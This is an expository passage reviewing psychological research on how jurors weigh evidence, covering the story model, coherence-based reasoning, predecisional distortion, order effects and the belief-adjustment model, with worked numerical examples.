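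Hastie's reply answers only part of the objection. The companies in his cases had made choices that hurt people, so jurors could form a story about them. A patent dispute, or a disagreement between two statisticians about whether a chemical causes cancer, may give jurors much less to build a story from. The Jury Expert suggests that the model may also not fully explain how jurors decide cases with an excuse defence, such as insanity. Both sides in such a case may agree on what the defendant did, and jurors must then decide how much to blame the defendant for it.

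Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that they worked mainly with criminal trials and did not study extremely violent or racially charged cases. The evidence for causation is narrower still. The students in the 1988 arrangement experiment chose between only two verdicts and did not deliberate. The prosecution's sentences came from the murder story that Pennington and Hastie had already identified in their interviews. This made the order easy to control but also ensured that the evidence contained a good story for jurors to find. Many real trials include a lot of testimony that doesn't belong to any story.

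### Tests with other jurors and other trials

Reardon (2008), in *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, tested the effect of presenting a case in story order, using students and community members. Participants watched a videotaped trial, then judged guilt and wrote down what they thought had happened, before and after about thirty minutes of deliberation. Reardon had some juries review the evidence first and others organize their discussion around the verdict. When students organized their discussion around the verdict, their stories favouring the prosecution were more consistent if the prosecution's case came in story order, as the model predicts. When students began with the evidence, those stories were more consistent if the defence's case came in story order. Community members showed the reverse of both patterns.

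The story model doesn't explain why the effect would change direction between students and other adults. Reardon did find that several measures of a story's consistency influenced judgments of guilt, and she describes this as some support for the idea that evidence order affects those judgments through the stories jurors construct. Her results give more support to the connection between story and verdict than to the claim that chronological evidence reliably helps the side that presents it.

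More recent studies have used realistic trials but have not rearranged the evidence. Willmott, Boduszek, Debowska and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction and Validation of the Juror Decision Scale*, showed a re-enacted rape trial to 324 people eligible for jury service, in 27 panels. The participants then completed a questionnaire based on the story model. Their answers helped predict their verdicts, which Willmott and colleagues interpret as early evidence that jurors apply the certainty principles. But the questionnaire, like the 1986 interviews, came after the trial, and someone who has decided to convict will probably also describe the prosecution's story as complete and believable.

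Kluwe (2015), in *The Influence of Racial and Crime Stereotypes on Jurors' Representations*, predicted that jurors would find the prosecution's story more coherent, and so convict more often, when the defendant faced a charge that people associate with his race. The match between race and crime had no such effect in an online sample or in two further studies. Because there was no bias for coherence to explain, the results are not evidence for or against the story model.

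It remains possible that some jurors start from a verdict. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, Willmott and Woodhams (2026) gave 156 people a questionnaire about their attitudes and personality, then showed them, in thirteen juries of twelve, the same video recreation of a real rape case. Participants who believed more strongly in rape myths, which are false beliefs that tend to blame victims or excuse attackers, were more likely to favour acquittal before deliberation, as were men.

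These jurors may have been inclined to acquit from the start and interpreted the evidence accordingly. The story model offers another explanation, that jurors relied on background knowledge to judge which account was plausible, and that this knowledge included a false belief about how victims behave. The study related attitudes to verdicts but didn't measure the stories that might link them, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

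Both may be true of the same juror. Lempert (1991), in *Telling Tales in Court*, suggests that as jurors build a story from the evidence, they are likely to give extra weight to evidence that fits the story they prefer and discount or disregard what contradicts it. A juror who has begun to see Johnson as a man bent on revenge may give little weight to his quiet supper at home, which makes the revenge story look stronger. The experiments with story order show that the arrangement of evidence can change the verdict, but not that influence runs only from evidence to story to verdict.

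## How does the search for coherence change the weight of evidence?

If Lempert is right, the evidence pushes a juror towards a verdict, and the emerging verdict changes how the juror reads the evidence. The legal scholar Dan Simon, in *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004), calls this coherence-based reasoning. He argues that it skews jurors' view of the facts towards the chosen decision, which then looks better supported than it was. Bayesian updating and weighted averaging have no such feedback from the judgment to the evidence.

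### A network of evidence and verdicts

Researchers model this feedback with a network. Each node stands for a claim, such as an item of evidence or a possible verdict. A node's activation runs from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance). Positive links join claims that support each other, and negative links join claims that conflict. Every link works both ways, so if the fibre evidence supports a guilty verdict, a guilty verdict also supports the fibre evidence.

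*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines coherence by these links. A person satisfies a positive link by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent position is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight. Nobody could check every combination, since a hundred claims can be accepted or rejected in about 10³⁰ ways. A network finds an approximate answer by adjusting all its nodes repeatedly until they stop changing.

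Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, used an updating rule that James McClelland and David Rumelhart had devised for a model of how people recognize words. In a common version of the rule, a node's input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. If a is the node's present activation and d is a small rate of decay, then:

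- With a positive input, new activation = a(1 − d) + input × (1 − a).
- With a negative input, new activation = a(1 − d) + input × (a + 1).

The last term in each line makes changes smaller as a node approaches its limit.

The robbery case again sets the fibres against the friend's alibi, with no witness to contradict the friend. The fibres have a positive link of 0.3 to "guilty", the alibi has a positive link of 0.3 to "not guilty", and a negative link of −0.6 joins the two verdicts. Decay is 0.05. The juror finds the fibres (0.20) slightly more convincing than the alibi (0.10) and has no view yet on the verdict.

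In the first round, "guilty" receives an input of 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06, and "not guilty" receives 0.03. In the second round, the verdicts begin to suppress each other. The alibi adds 0.0285 to the input for "not guilty", but "guilty" subtracts 0.036, so the net input is already negative.

| Round | Fibres | Alibi | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
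| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| 8 | 0.44 | −0.16 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Settled | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0.94 | −0.94 |

The juror mildly believed the alibi at first but ends up firmly rejecting it, although nobody has offered a new reason to doubt the friend. The example exaggerates this shift because neither item is linked to what the juror already knows. Fuller models represent that knowledge with a unit whose activation never changes, and they link items to it. Strong links to that unit make an item harder to dismiss.

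### Rating the same arguments before and after a verdict

Holyoak and Simon looked for this pattern in people. They first asked students to rate separate statements on a scale from −5 to 5. Each statement was about a different company or person, or a general question of policy. A few minutes later the students acted as judges in a libel case. Jack Smith, an investor, had posted a gloomy message online about a software company called Quest, which then went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true, whether it caused the collapse, what Smith's motive was, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which cannot. The students had already rated these points in neutral settings, and they rated them again after giving a verdict.

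Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before reading the case, the two groups differed little in their average support for the positions Quest would take (0.37 and −0.20 on an eleven-point scale). After reading the same material, each group had moved a little over a point in opposite directions, to 1.42 and −1.56. The students' separate opinions also became more closely related. Of the 21 possible correlations among the six points and the verdict, two were significantly positive before the students read the case and twenty were afterwards.

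These shifts could be justifications made after the decision. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told some students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding. While they waited, the students gave a preliminary leaning and a set of ratings. Nearly all of the shift had occurred by then. However, the students had just stated a leaning, and some may have privately made up their minds. Holyoak and Simon reply that six of the thirty later changed sides without receiving any new information, so not all of the leanings were firm decisions.

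Another experiment gives better evidence of cause because the experimenters randomly assigned students to two versions of the case that differed in one fact. Smith had a history either of constructive criticism or of unscrupulous attacks on companies. When the history was bad, 78% of students decided for Quest, compared with 28% when it was good. The two groups' views on points other than motive also diverged, from −0.27 and 0.01 before the case to 0.93 and −0.71 after it.

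Not all of this is a mistake, since Smith's record of dishonest attacks is some reason to doubt that his latest message was true. But it is no reason to think that the Internet resembles a newspaper. The differences between the two groups on that point and on the regulation of online speech were too small to be reliable. The groups differed clearly on whether the message was true, what caused the collapse and whether Smith had broken a company rule. Holyoak and Simon found that statistical models in which Smith's record directly affected his credibility on several points fitted the data less well than a model in which the influence passed through the verdict. Smith's record even had a small effect on an unrelated question in a second case, about whether employees or new computers deserved credit for a company's profits.

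The students remembered their first ratings poorly. When Holyoak and Simon asked them to reproduce those ratings about half an hour later, students who had decided for Smith recalled an average of −0.81, but their actual average had been −0.34. Those who had decided for Quest recalled an average of 0.16, but theirs had been −0.10. The students' current opinions predicted what they recalled better than their original ratings did. People who misremember their initial views in this way will have difficulty noticing that the case has changed how they read the evidence.

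Simon's later studies, in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, used a case that depended on complex facts. Varying the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof changed how many people chose each verdict, but the pattern of shifts stayed the same. When people changed their preferred verdict, their ratings of the facts changed to match.

*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) removed a possible flaw in this kind of study by randomizing both the order of the evidence and which side each item favoured. The 306 mock jurors still showed coherence shifts, without being aware of them. Their interim leanings also affected how they interpreted later ambiguous evidence. But Carbone found no coherence shifts among practising public defenders, so the effect may not extend to everyone who evaluates a criminal case.

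### A computer model of two jurors

The story model has no formula for combining its certainty principles. ECHO, a computer program by the philosopher Paul Thagard, supplies one. It implements the theory of Thagard's *Explanatory coherence*, in which a hypothesis coheres with the facts it explains and conflicts with hypotheses that contradict it or compete to explain the same facts. A hypothesis coheres less strongly with a fact when many other hypotheses are needed to explain it. Observations have some credibility of their own, so a theory needs more than internal consistency to be accepted. ECHO represents these relations as a network and updates it until it stabilizes.

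Byrne (1995), in *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, applied ECHO to two of the jurors Pennington and Hastie had interviewed about the Johnson trial. Juror 109 had voted not guilty, and Juror 128 had voted for first-degree murder. Critics had objected that ECHO's programmers choose the explanations themselves, so Byrne took these from the causal maps of the jurors' own stories. He added the legal features of the four verdicts and nineteen statements from the testimony, some of which contradicted each other. The verdicts finished with these activations:

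| Verdict | Juror 109 | Juror 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty (self-defence) | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| Manslaughter | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Second-degree murder | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| First-degree murder | 0.03 | 0.57 |

For both jurors, the verdict they had chosen has the highest figure, though for Juror 128 it only narrowly exceeds the figure for second-degree murder. All of Johnson's own evidence ended with positive activation in Juror 109's network, while almost all of it ended with negative activation in Juror 128's. Adding the contradictory testimony made both networks more coherent.

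This is a modest test. Byrne modelled only two jurors, and he began with stories they had told after reaching their verdicts, so a match was likely. He also had to decide himself how the testimony connected to each story, although the simulation produced the same two verdicts without the testimony. The simulation shows that a single mechanism can produce two confident and opposed readings of one witness, but not that the jurors' minds worked that way.

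### Leaning before the evidence is in

Holyoak and Simon's students read the whole case before rating it again. Jurors hear evidence over days, so the more pressing worry is that, before they reach a decision, they may interpret each new item as favouring the side they already lean towards. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion.

*Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (American Psychological Association, 2001) describes experiments in which Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo tested for this distortion. They gave 126 students a mock civil case and 122 a mock criminal case, and later repeated the method with 148 people from the jury pool of a Wisconsin courthouse. Participants first watched the 20-minute video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which warns against hasty conclusions. They then read the background, opening arguments and witness affidavits.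 After each item they marked which side it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how confident they were that this verdict would win.

Among the students, 75% distorted the evidence at least somewhat in favour of the verdict they were leaning towards. Among the prospective jurors, 85% did, and their distortion was about twice as large. Random variation in the ratings alone would make some people, perhaps as many as half, appear to distort the evidence this way, so the percentages overstate how common the bias is. The amount of distortion is more informative, and it rose with a person's confidence in the leading verdict. Carlson and Russo think the prospective jurors distorted more because they came with firmer beliefs and so became confident sooner. The experiments did not isolate the cause, since the two groups also differed in age, setting and much else.

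Asking people which side is ahead after each piece of evidence may encourage them to take sides, which real jurors don't have to do until the end of the trial. But the result is still a problem for courts, because the participants had just received the usual warning to keep an open mind.

### Dislike and publicity

A juror's leaning can also come from outside the evidence. Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, analysed three experiments in which 2,041 people recruited online read about a civil trial. They gave a verdict, reported how strongly they felt anger and similar emotions towards the defendant, and rated evidence that had nothing to do with the defendant's conduct. Those with stronger negative feelings agreed more with the plaintiff's unrelated evidence and less with the defence's. They also found the defendant liable more often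 and awarded more damages, whether or not a judge had asked them beforehand to put their biases aside.

Jurors who think a defendant is callous may reasonably find it easier to believe that he acted callously, but their view of him should not change what they think the plaintiff did. However, Phalen and colleagues measured the feelings after the trial instead of inducing them. Coherence-based reasoning predicts the same association if people first find the plaintiff's evidence convincing and then become angry. An earlier experiment that Phalen and colleagues describe gives more reason to think feelings can be the cause. People given information meant to arouse sympathy for a defendant, such as that a drunk driver had killed her brother, interpreted the facts more favourably to her and were more likely to find her innocent.

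*Why wasn't O.J. convicted?* (2003) adds emotion to the network model. It compares simulations of the Simpson jurors based on explanation alone, on probabilities, and on explanation combined with emotion, and concludes that the combined version gives the most plausible account of the acquittal. Hastie and Pennington had explained the same verdict without giving emotion this role, and one trial is not enough to show which account is right.

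News coverage can give jurors a leaning before the trial begins. *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes two ways this could happen. In the story model, jurors use the coverage to start a story and then ignore or misread testimony that does not fit. In predecisional distortion, the coverage gives one side a lead, and jurors interpret the testimony in that side's favour. Either way, the coverage can influence a verdict even if jurors try to decide on the trial evidence alone, because it has already changed how they interpret that evidence.

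### Does the first item win or the last?

In the robbery example's network, the side heard first can have the advantage. Suppose the juror hears about the fibres, at 0.20, and thinks about the verdict for four rounds before hearing the alibi. By then "guilty" has reached 0.27 and "not guilty" has fallen to −0.19. The juror eventually rejects an alibi of equal strength, and even one three times as strong, at 0.60. The stronger alibi would have led to acquittal if it had come after only two rounds.

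But the network can also favour the last item. Suppose the juror does not connect anything to a verdict until they have heard both items. During the same four rounds, the fibres fade from 0.20 to 0.16. The alibi then arrives at 0.20, has the small initial lead, and wins. The items and links are the same as in the case where the fibres won, and the only difference is when the juror began to think about the verdict.

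The theory does not specify that time, how fast earlier evidence fades, or what the juror is attending to. Thagard and Verbeurgt point out that someone who accepts or rejects each claim as it arrives, without reconsidering earlier ones, may keep the weaker of two hypotheses because it came first. They suggest that limited memory and attention may lead people to reason somewhat like this. Standard ECHO has no such limits. A variant called *WanderECHO* adds a focus of attention that moves around the network, but a juror's attention could stay on the latest witness just as easily as it could return to the first.

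In *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (Ruva, Mayes and colleagues, 2012), mock jurors read eight news stories over ten to twelve days before watching a murder trial. Some read both positive and negative stories about the case, in different orders. As they read, these jurors' view of which side was ahead followed the most recent stories, but their distortion of the stories and their verdicts after the trial followed the earliest ones. A juror's stated leaning partway through a case is therefore an unreliable guide to which evidence will matter most in the end.

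### When coherence helps

It is often sensible to use one judgment to inform another. A reader who cannot make out a smudged letter can usually identify it correctly from the rest of the word. Jurors in the Simpson trial likewise had good reason to let their opinion of the detective affect how they judged the glove.

It is hard to use a connection between pieces of evidence without counting it twice. In the robbery case, the fibres take a juror from even odds to an 80% probability of guilt, which is a good reason to suspect that the friend is lying or mistaken. But the alibi, with its likelihood ratio of 1/2, should still bring the probability down to 67%. A juror who dismisses it because the defendant is probably guilty stays at 80%. If growing conviction then doubles the likelihood ratio the juror assigns to the fibres, the probability rises to 89%. The juror has now used the fibres as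 evidence of guilt, as a reason to ignore the alibi and, through the verdict, as a reason to trust the fibres themselves.

Coherence is most useful when the pieces of evidence bear on one another and some are well established independently, as a clear DNA match might be. The danger is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous and evenly balanced, because a small and perhaps irrelevant preference can then decide the outcome. In Holyoak and Simon's first experiment, the only prior opinion that reliably predicted the verdict was about whether the law should regulate communication on the Internet. Their simulation of the case started with a slight leaning on that question and ended with a verdict for Smith at an activation of 0.92. Because the program includes some randomness, other runs of the same network ended with an equally coherent verdict for Quest.

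The students split almost evenly over the verdict, yet 75% of them gave their confidence one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale.

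## Does evidence heard first or last count for more?

Jurors who reason for coherence could favour either the first item of evidence or the last, depending on when they begin to think about a verdict. American trial lawyers learn to put their strong points first and last and their weak ones in the middle, and many believe that the beginning matters most. *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (Mitchell, 2000) reports that lawyers widely quote a statistic that 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements, before hearing any witnesses. Mitchell traces it to a 1985 article by Donald Vinson, who gave a range of 80 to 90% and cited trial simulations and interviews with jurors. A specialist in lawyers' arguments wrote that she had never found the study behind it. The figure can't have come from real trials, because nobody may stop a trial to ask the jurors whom they favour.

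Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, made a more careful case for primacy. He reviewed research on a "law of primacy", which held that the side speaking first on a controversial issue changes more opinions, other things being equal. Although Lawson knew that this happened only under certain conditions, he predicted "with a reasonably high degree of confidence" that primacy influences jurors (quoted in Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*). Vernon Stone reported a primacy effect in jurors' decisions a year later, but most later experiments with trial evidence have found the opposite.

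### Swapping the two sides

In an experiment that Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli published in 1972, two actors presented the two sides of a case, according to the Lausanne criminology bulletin Crimiscope. Spottswood's *Ordering Proof* (2015) reports that the evidence was a list of isolated facts, with no narrative or summing-up. The experimenters varied which side went first and where each side put its strongest facts.

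In the most informative comparison, the first side began with its strongest facts and the second side finished with its strongest. Participants rated the accused's conduct from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more lawful. The average was 6.77 when the defence went last and 3.5 when the prosecution did, a difference of more than a third of the scale in favour of the side that went last.

Qiao and Lagnado report that Norman Anderson also found a recency effect in 1959, when he presented prosecution and defence evidence in different orders, and that Adrian Furnham replicated it in 1986.

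### A mock trial with the structure of a real one

Donald Pennington (not the Nancy Pennington of the story model) objected in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) that experiments like these did not adequately simulate a courtroom trial. His own mock trial had opening statements, cross-examination of witnesses, and a judge who summed up the evidence, as in an English court. He varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony, and found a primacy effect. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt and the testimony pointing to guilt both came first.

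Spottswood thinks the summing-up may explain the difference, because it put a pause between the last witness and the verdict. In experiments with lists of words, a pause can eliminate the recency effect. People who recalled one list immediately remembered over 90% of the last words, about 65% of the first and 40% of those in the middle. When other experimenters distracted people for 10 or 30 seconds before the test, people still remembered the first words better than the middle ones, but no longer the last words. If jurors remember testimony the way people remember lists of words, any recency effect would be gone before they began to deliberate.

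But the judge's summing-up did more than delay the verdict. It also went over the evidence again, so the last thing these mock jurors heard was a review of the whole case rather than one side's final witness. Pennington's experiment cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the review, and Spottswood notes that later researchers do not appear to have repeated this feature. Pennington also changed the order of different parts of the trial than Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli did. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, so his result is better evidence about which witness a lawyer should call first than about which side should go first.

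### Moving one strong piece of evidence

In Costabile and Klein (2005), mock jurors convicted more often when the last witness gave the same critical piece of incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. Memory seems to account for much of this recency effect, because most of it disappeared when Costabile and Klein controlled statistically for how well people remembered the evidence. In *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials*, just over a fifth of mock jurors forgot that police had recorded the defendant confessing to the murder on a wiretap, and those who forgot were less likely to convict. Some of them, however, may have forgotten the confession because they had already decided to acquit.

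Four experiments in *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) varied the position of strong and weak evidence. In the first three, participants read a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. They convicted more often when the trial ended with a strong piece than with a weak one. One strong piece was always a video confession. The other was fingerprint evidence in two of the experiments and DNA evidence in the third, so this recency effect did not depend on one kind of forensic evidence. The last experiment looked further for primacy, using a different trial with six pieces of evidence, but found recency again.

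These results are compatible with predecisional distortion, which ought to favour whatever came first, because distortion can make a strong final item less persuasive without cancelling its effect. Charman and colleagues (2016) found both effects when they gave participants DNA evidence and an alibi. The first item affected how people evaluated the second, but the second had more influence on their overall judgment of guilt. Spottswood also lists Carlson and Russo's experiment on distortion as one in which recency dominated.

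### A prediction of primacy that failed

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Law and order effects*, expected to find primacy. They reasoned that people who first see only incriminating evidence will commit themselves to the view that the suspect is guilty, feel uncomfortable when contrary evidence arrives, and play it down to relieve the discomfort. To test this, they had 407 law students read about the shooting of a taxi driver and then see four pieces of evidence: an eyewitness identification, a hair comparison, a shoeprint comparison and CCTV footage. Each piece had an incriminating and an exonerating version, and the researchers had checked beforehand that all were about equally strong.

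The students rated the likelihood of guilt from 0 to 100 after the case summary and after each pair of items:

| Order of the evidence | After two items | After all four |
|---|---|---|
| Two incriminating, then two exonerating | 71 | 42 |
| Two exonerating, then two incriminating | 27 | 53 |
| Alternating, ending with exonerating | 43 | 43 |
| Alternating, ending with incriminating | 55 | 55 |

In the first two rows, students who saw the incriminating evidence last finished 10 points higher than those who saw it first, so they did not hold on to their early opinions. The difference is a modest 0.42 of a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.11 to 0.75. The students also felt little discomfort, with average ratings below 3 on a seven-point scale in every group.

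Maegherman and colleagues had expected alternation to stop students from committing themselves early. Yet of the two alternating groups, the one whose last item was incriminating again gave the higher final rating, by 12 points. The planned tests did not compare these two groups, so the gap only suggests that mixing the two sides' evidence leaves an advantage for whichever side supplies the final item.

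The order of the evidence made no reliable difference to how many students would convict. All four final averages were near 50, far from proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a shift of 10 points would change few students' verdicts. The students also did not rate the last items as more important than the others, which suggests that they were unaware of the effect.

### Do all jurors respond to order in the same way?

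Saul Kassin and colleagues (1990) presented one side's argument, then a video of a confession, then the other side's argument. Participants with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, were influenced more by the first argument (primacy), and the others were influenced more by the last (recency). If this is right, an experiment that mixes the two groups could find no order effect on average even though the order influenced nearly everyone.

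Karene Saad found a different pattern in a thesis experiment with 224 participants and a case about a stabbing. The order of the arguments affected how culpable people with a low need for cognition thought the defendant was. People with a high need for cognition relied on the strength of the arguments instead. Both experiments suggest that personality matters, but their results conflict on whether order affects people who enjoy thinking hard.

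### What the experiments have in common

The table compares seven of these experiments or series. In each, the results are the judgments of individuals, not of juries that had deliberated.

| Experiment | What the experimenters moved | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) | Whole sides, and strong facts within each side | Facts read aloud | Recency, up to 3.3 points on a ten-point scale |
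| Donald Pennington (1982) | Witnesses and their testimony | Mock trial with a judge's summing-up | Primacy in guilty verdicts |
| Kassin and colleagues (1990) | Two opposed arguments | Arguments and a video | Primacy or recency, depending on need for cognition |
| Costabile and Klein (2005) | One critical item | Testimony with cross-examination | Recency in guilty verdicts |
| *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) | Strong and weak items | Written trial | Recency in guilty verdicts |
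| Maegherman and colleagues (2021) | Incriminating and exonerating items | Written summary | Recency of 10 points in guilt ratings, none in convictions |
| Qiao and Lagnado (2025) | Whole sides | Written summary | Recency of 19 points when people judged after every item, otherwise none |

Recency is the more common result. Several experiments outside the table also found it, including Anderson's, Furnham's and, according to Temple Law, one by Engel, Timme and Glöckner in 2020. Stone found primacy instead, and in 1983 Philip Tetlock also found primacy when evidence of guilt came first.

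A simple count is misleading, however, because some experimenters moved individual items of evidence and others moved a side's whole case. Most of the recent evidence for recency comes from moving individual items. It suggests that a strong piece of evidence has more influence at the end of a short case that people judge straight away. There is less evidence that a side gains by presenting its whole case last. Among the experimenters in the table, only Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli, and Qiao and Lagnado, swapped the two sides' complete evidence, and Qiao and Lagnado found an effect in only one of their two conditions.

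The experiments that found no effect are also weaker evidence than they look. Qiao and Lagnado tested about 40 people per order in each condition. When conviction rates are near 50%, two groups of that size have to differ by about 22 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An experiment this size could easily miss a 10-point difference, which would matter a great deal to defendants.

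### From a short summary to a real trial

Participants usually gave their verdicts as soon as the evidence ended. Of the seven experiments that Spottswood compares, only Pennington's had anything between the end of the evidence and the verdict, and in that experiment earlier evidence counted for more. Verdicts also agreed with the earliest material in the experiment by Ruva and colleagues. Although that material was pretrial publicity rather than evidence, its spacing was much closer to that of a long trial.

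Longer intervals don't always favour what came first. Spottswood points out that people remember where they parked yesterday better than where they parked last month. He expects the same recency effect when someone has to keep track of many similar facts over a long period, as a judge does when hearing one case after another. A juror in a three-week trial with a dozen similar witnesses might be in a similar position. No experiment in the table lasted long enough to test this.

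Deliberation could make an order effect smaller or larger. It should help with forgetting. If a fifth of jurors forget a confession, two or three members of a twelve-person jury will have forgotten it, and the rest can remind them. A recency effect that depends on memory, as most of Costabile and Klein's did, might therefore disappear within the first few minutes of discussion.

Juries usually adopt the verdict that most of their members favoured at the start of deliberation, and this can magnify a small shift in individual opinion. Suppose the order of the evidence raises each juror's chance of favouring conviction from 45% to 55%, and that the jurors form their opinions independently. The chance that at least seven of the twelve favour conviction then rises from 26% to 53%.

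Some evidence that recency can affect juries' collective verdicts comes from research, described by JD Supra, on letting jurors discuss a case before the trial is over. Evidence that came after the discussion had relatively more influence on the jury's verdict than evidence that came before it, though the discussion, not the order alone, produced this effect.

### Why confidence in primacy faded

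Lawson extrapolated from research on persuasion to the courtroom. Primacy does occur in other settings. In one experiment that Spottswood describes, people were nearly twice as likely to choose an inferior product when they learned its good points first. In another, doctors reading about hypothetical patients preferred the diagnosis that explained the earliest symptoms.

People judging a trial may listen differently from shoppers, who have no duty to wait for the case against a product after hearing good things about it. Thibaut and Walker suggested that people judging a trial hold off committing themselves and so remain especially receptive to later evidence. Lawson had found a study in which warning people about the power of first impressions reduced primacy, and courts routinely give jurors a similar warning.

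Spottswood still expects evidence heard first to count for more in most real trials, because jurors interpret ambiguous evidence in light of their first theory and then wait for instructions before they decide. His argument relies heavily on Pennington's experiment and on inferences from research outside the courtroom. He acknowledges the uncertainty and proposes that a few federal district courts try a different order of proof and compare the outcomes with those of ordinary trials.

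## Why does order sometimes matter and sometimes not?

Recency is the most common result in experiments with trial evidence, but some experimenters found primacy and others found no effect. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, a theory of when each should happen. Like the meter model, it represents a juror's belief in guilt as a single quantity that rises and falls as evidence arrives, but the effect of each item also depends on what the juror already believes.

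### How the model produces recency

Belief in guilt runs from 0 to 1. Each item of evidence has a strength, which is positive if it points to guilt and negative if it points to innocence. The juror follows this rule:

new belief = old belief + weight × strength

An item that points to innocence gets a weight proportional to the juror's earlier belief in guilt, while an item that points to guilt gets a weight proportional to one minus that belief. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. The more strongly people believe something, the more a negative item lowers their belief and the less a positive item raises it.

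Suppose a juror starts with a belief of 0.5 and hears one item for guilt and one for innocence, each with a strength of 0.4. In the simplest version, the weight of each item equals the juror's belief just before hearing it, or one minus that belief.

- Guilt first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, then 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42.
- Innocence first: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30, then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The item for innocence lowers a belief of 0.70 by 0.28 but a belief of 0.50 by only 0.20, so it has a larger effect when it comes second. These strengths are invented, but the direction agrees with Maegherman and colleagues' finding that late evidence influenced ratings of guilt the most.

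Algebraically, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), whatever the juror believed at the start. Order should therefore matter most when both sides have strong evidence, and not at all when both items point the same way. Two incriminating items of 0.4 take the juror from 0.5 to 0.70 and then to 0.82, and if their strengths differed, swapping them would still give the same final belief.

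*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experimental tests of these predictions. People showed recency when the items conflicted, and more of it when the items were further apart in value. The effect persisted even when the experimenters trained people to understand the task. Accounting researchers have also used the model widely, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews their studies.

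However, the rule can't explain every result. Under it, any evidence of innocence lowers belief in guilt, but McKenzie, Lee and Chen found that a weak defence story can leave jurors more convinced of guilt than no defence story.

### What the model predicts for different tasks

Recency follows from the rule only if people adjust their belief after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that whether they do so depends on the response mode, the length of the series and the complexity of the task. For evidence that points both ways, they predicted:

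| Task | One judgment at the end | A judgment after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

In a short, simple task, people who judge only at the end start from the first piece of information and adjust once for everything that follows. The first item therefore has more influence than any later one.

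A task is simple if each piece of evidence is a single item of a familiar kind, and complex if there is a lot of information or it is unfamiliar. Qiao and Lagnado explain that, in Hogarth and Einhorn's view, saving up complex evidence for one final calculation demands too much memory. On this view, people instead update their judgment as they go, so they show recency, giving more weight to later evidence, whether they are asked for a judgment after each item or only at the end.

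In a long series, later items have less effect because people tire and because the evidence they have already heard makes their opinion harder to change.

A criminal trial is both complex and long. In the model, complexity favours recency and length favours primacy, but the model doesn't specify how strong each effect is, so it makes no clear prediction for a three-week trial. Most jury experiments use a few pieces of evidence about a complicated case, and for these the model predicts recency whether people judge once or repeatedly.

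Hogarth and Einhorn also found a difference between response modes when people estimated the average of a sequence of numbers. According to *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), people who gave repeated estimates behaved as if they stored a single value and moved it part of the way towards each new number. Those who answered only at the end behaved more as if they had stored several of the numbers and averaged them. Only someone who has kept the separate numbers can still compare them with one another.

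### Stories at the end, adjustments along the way

Pennington and Hastie found a similar difference with trial evidence in Experiments 2 and 3 of their 1992 paper. Mock jurors who made one overall judgment at the end of the case reasoned as the story model describes, and neither Bayesian nor linear updating fitted their judgments. When mock jurors judged guilt after each block of evidence, an anchor-and-adjust model fitted their judgments instead. In models of this kind, such as Hogarth and Einhorn's, the current belief is the anchor, and each new block of evidence moves it up or down.

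A missing piece of the story affects the two ways of reasoning differently. Suppose a late witness in the Johnson trial testifies that Johnson had talked of getting even. For a juror who keeps a running figure, this is one more item with its own strength. For a juror who is building a story, it also connects the threat in the bar to the knife and the return, so it changes what the earlier evidence means. Pennington and Hastie found that a story's completeness affected decisions more in the conditions where people were more likely to construct one. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues note in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025) that people were also more confident when they waited until the end to judge than when they judged item by item.

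Asking people for a running judgment may therefore change how they reason as well as record what they think. This is a problem for any experiment that tracks jurors' opinions through a case, and for anyone who wants running estimates from the judge of an AI debate.

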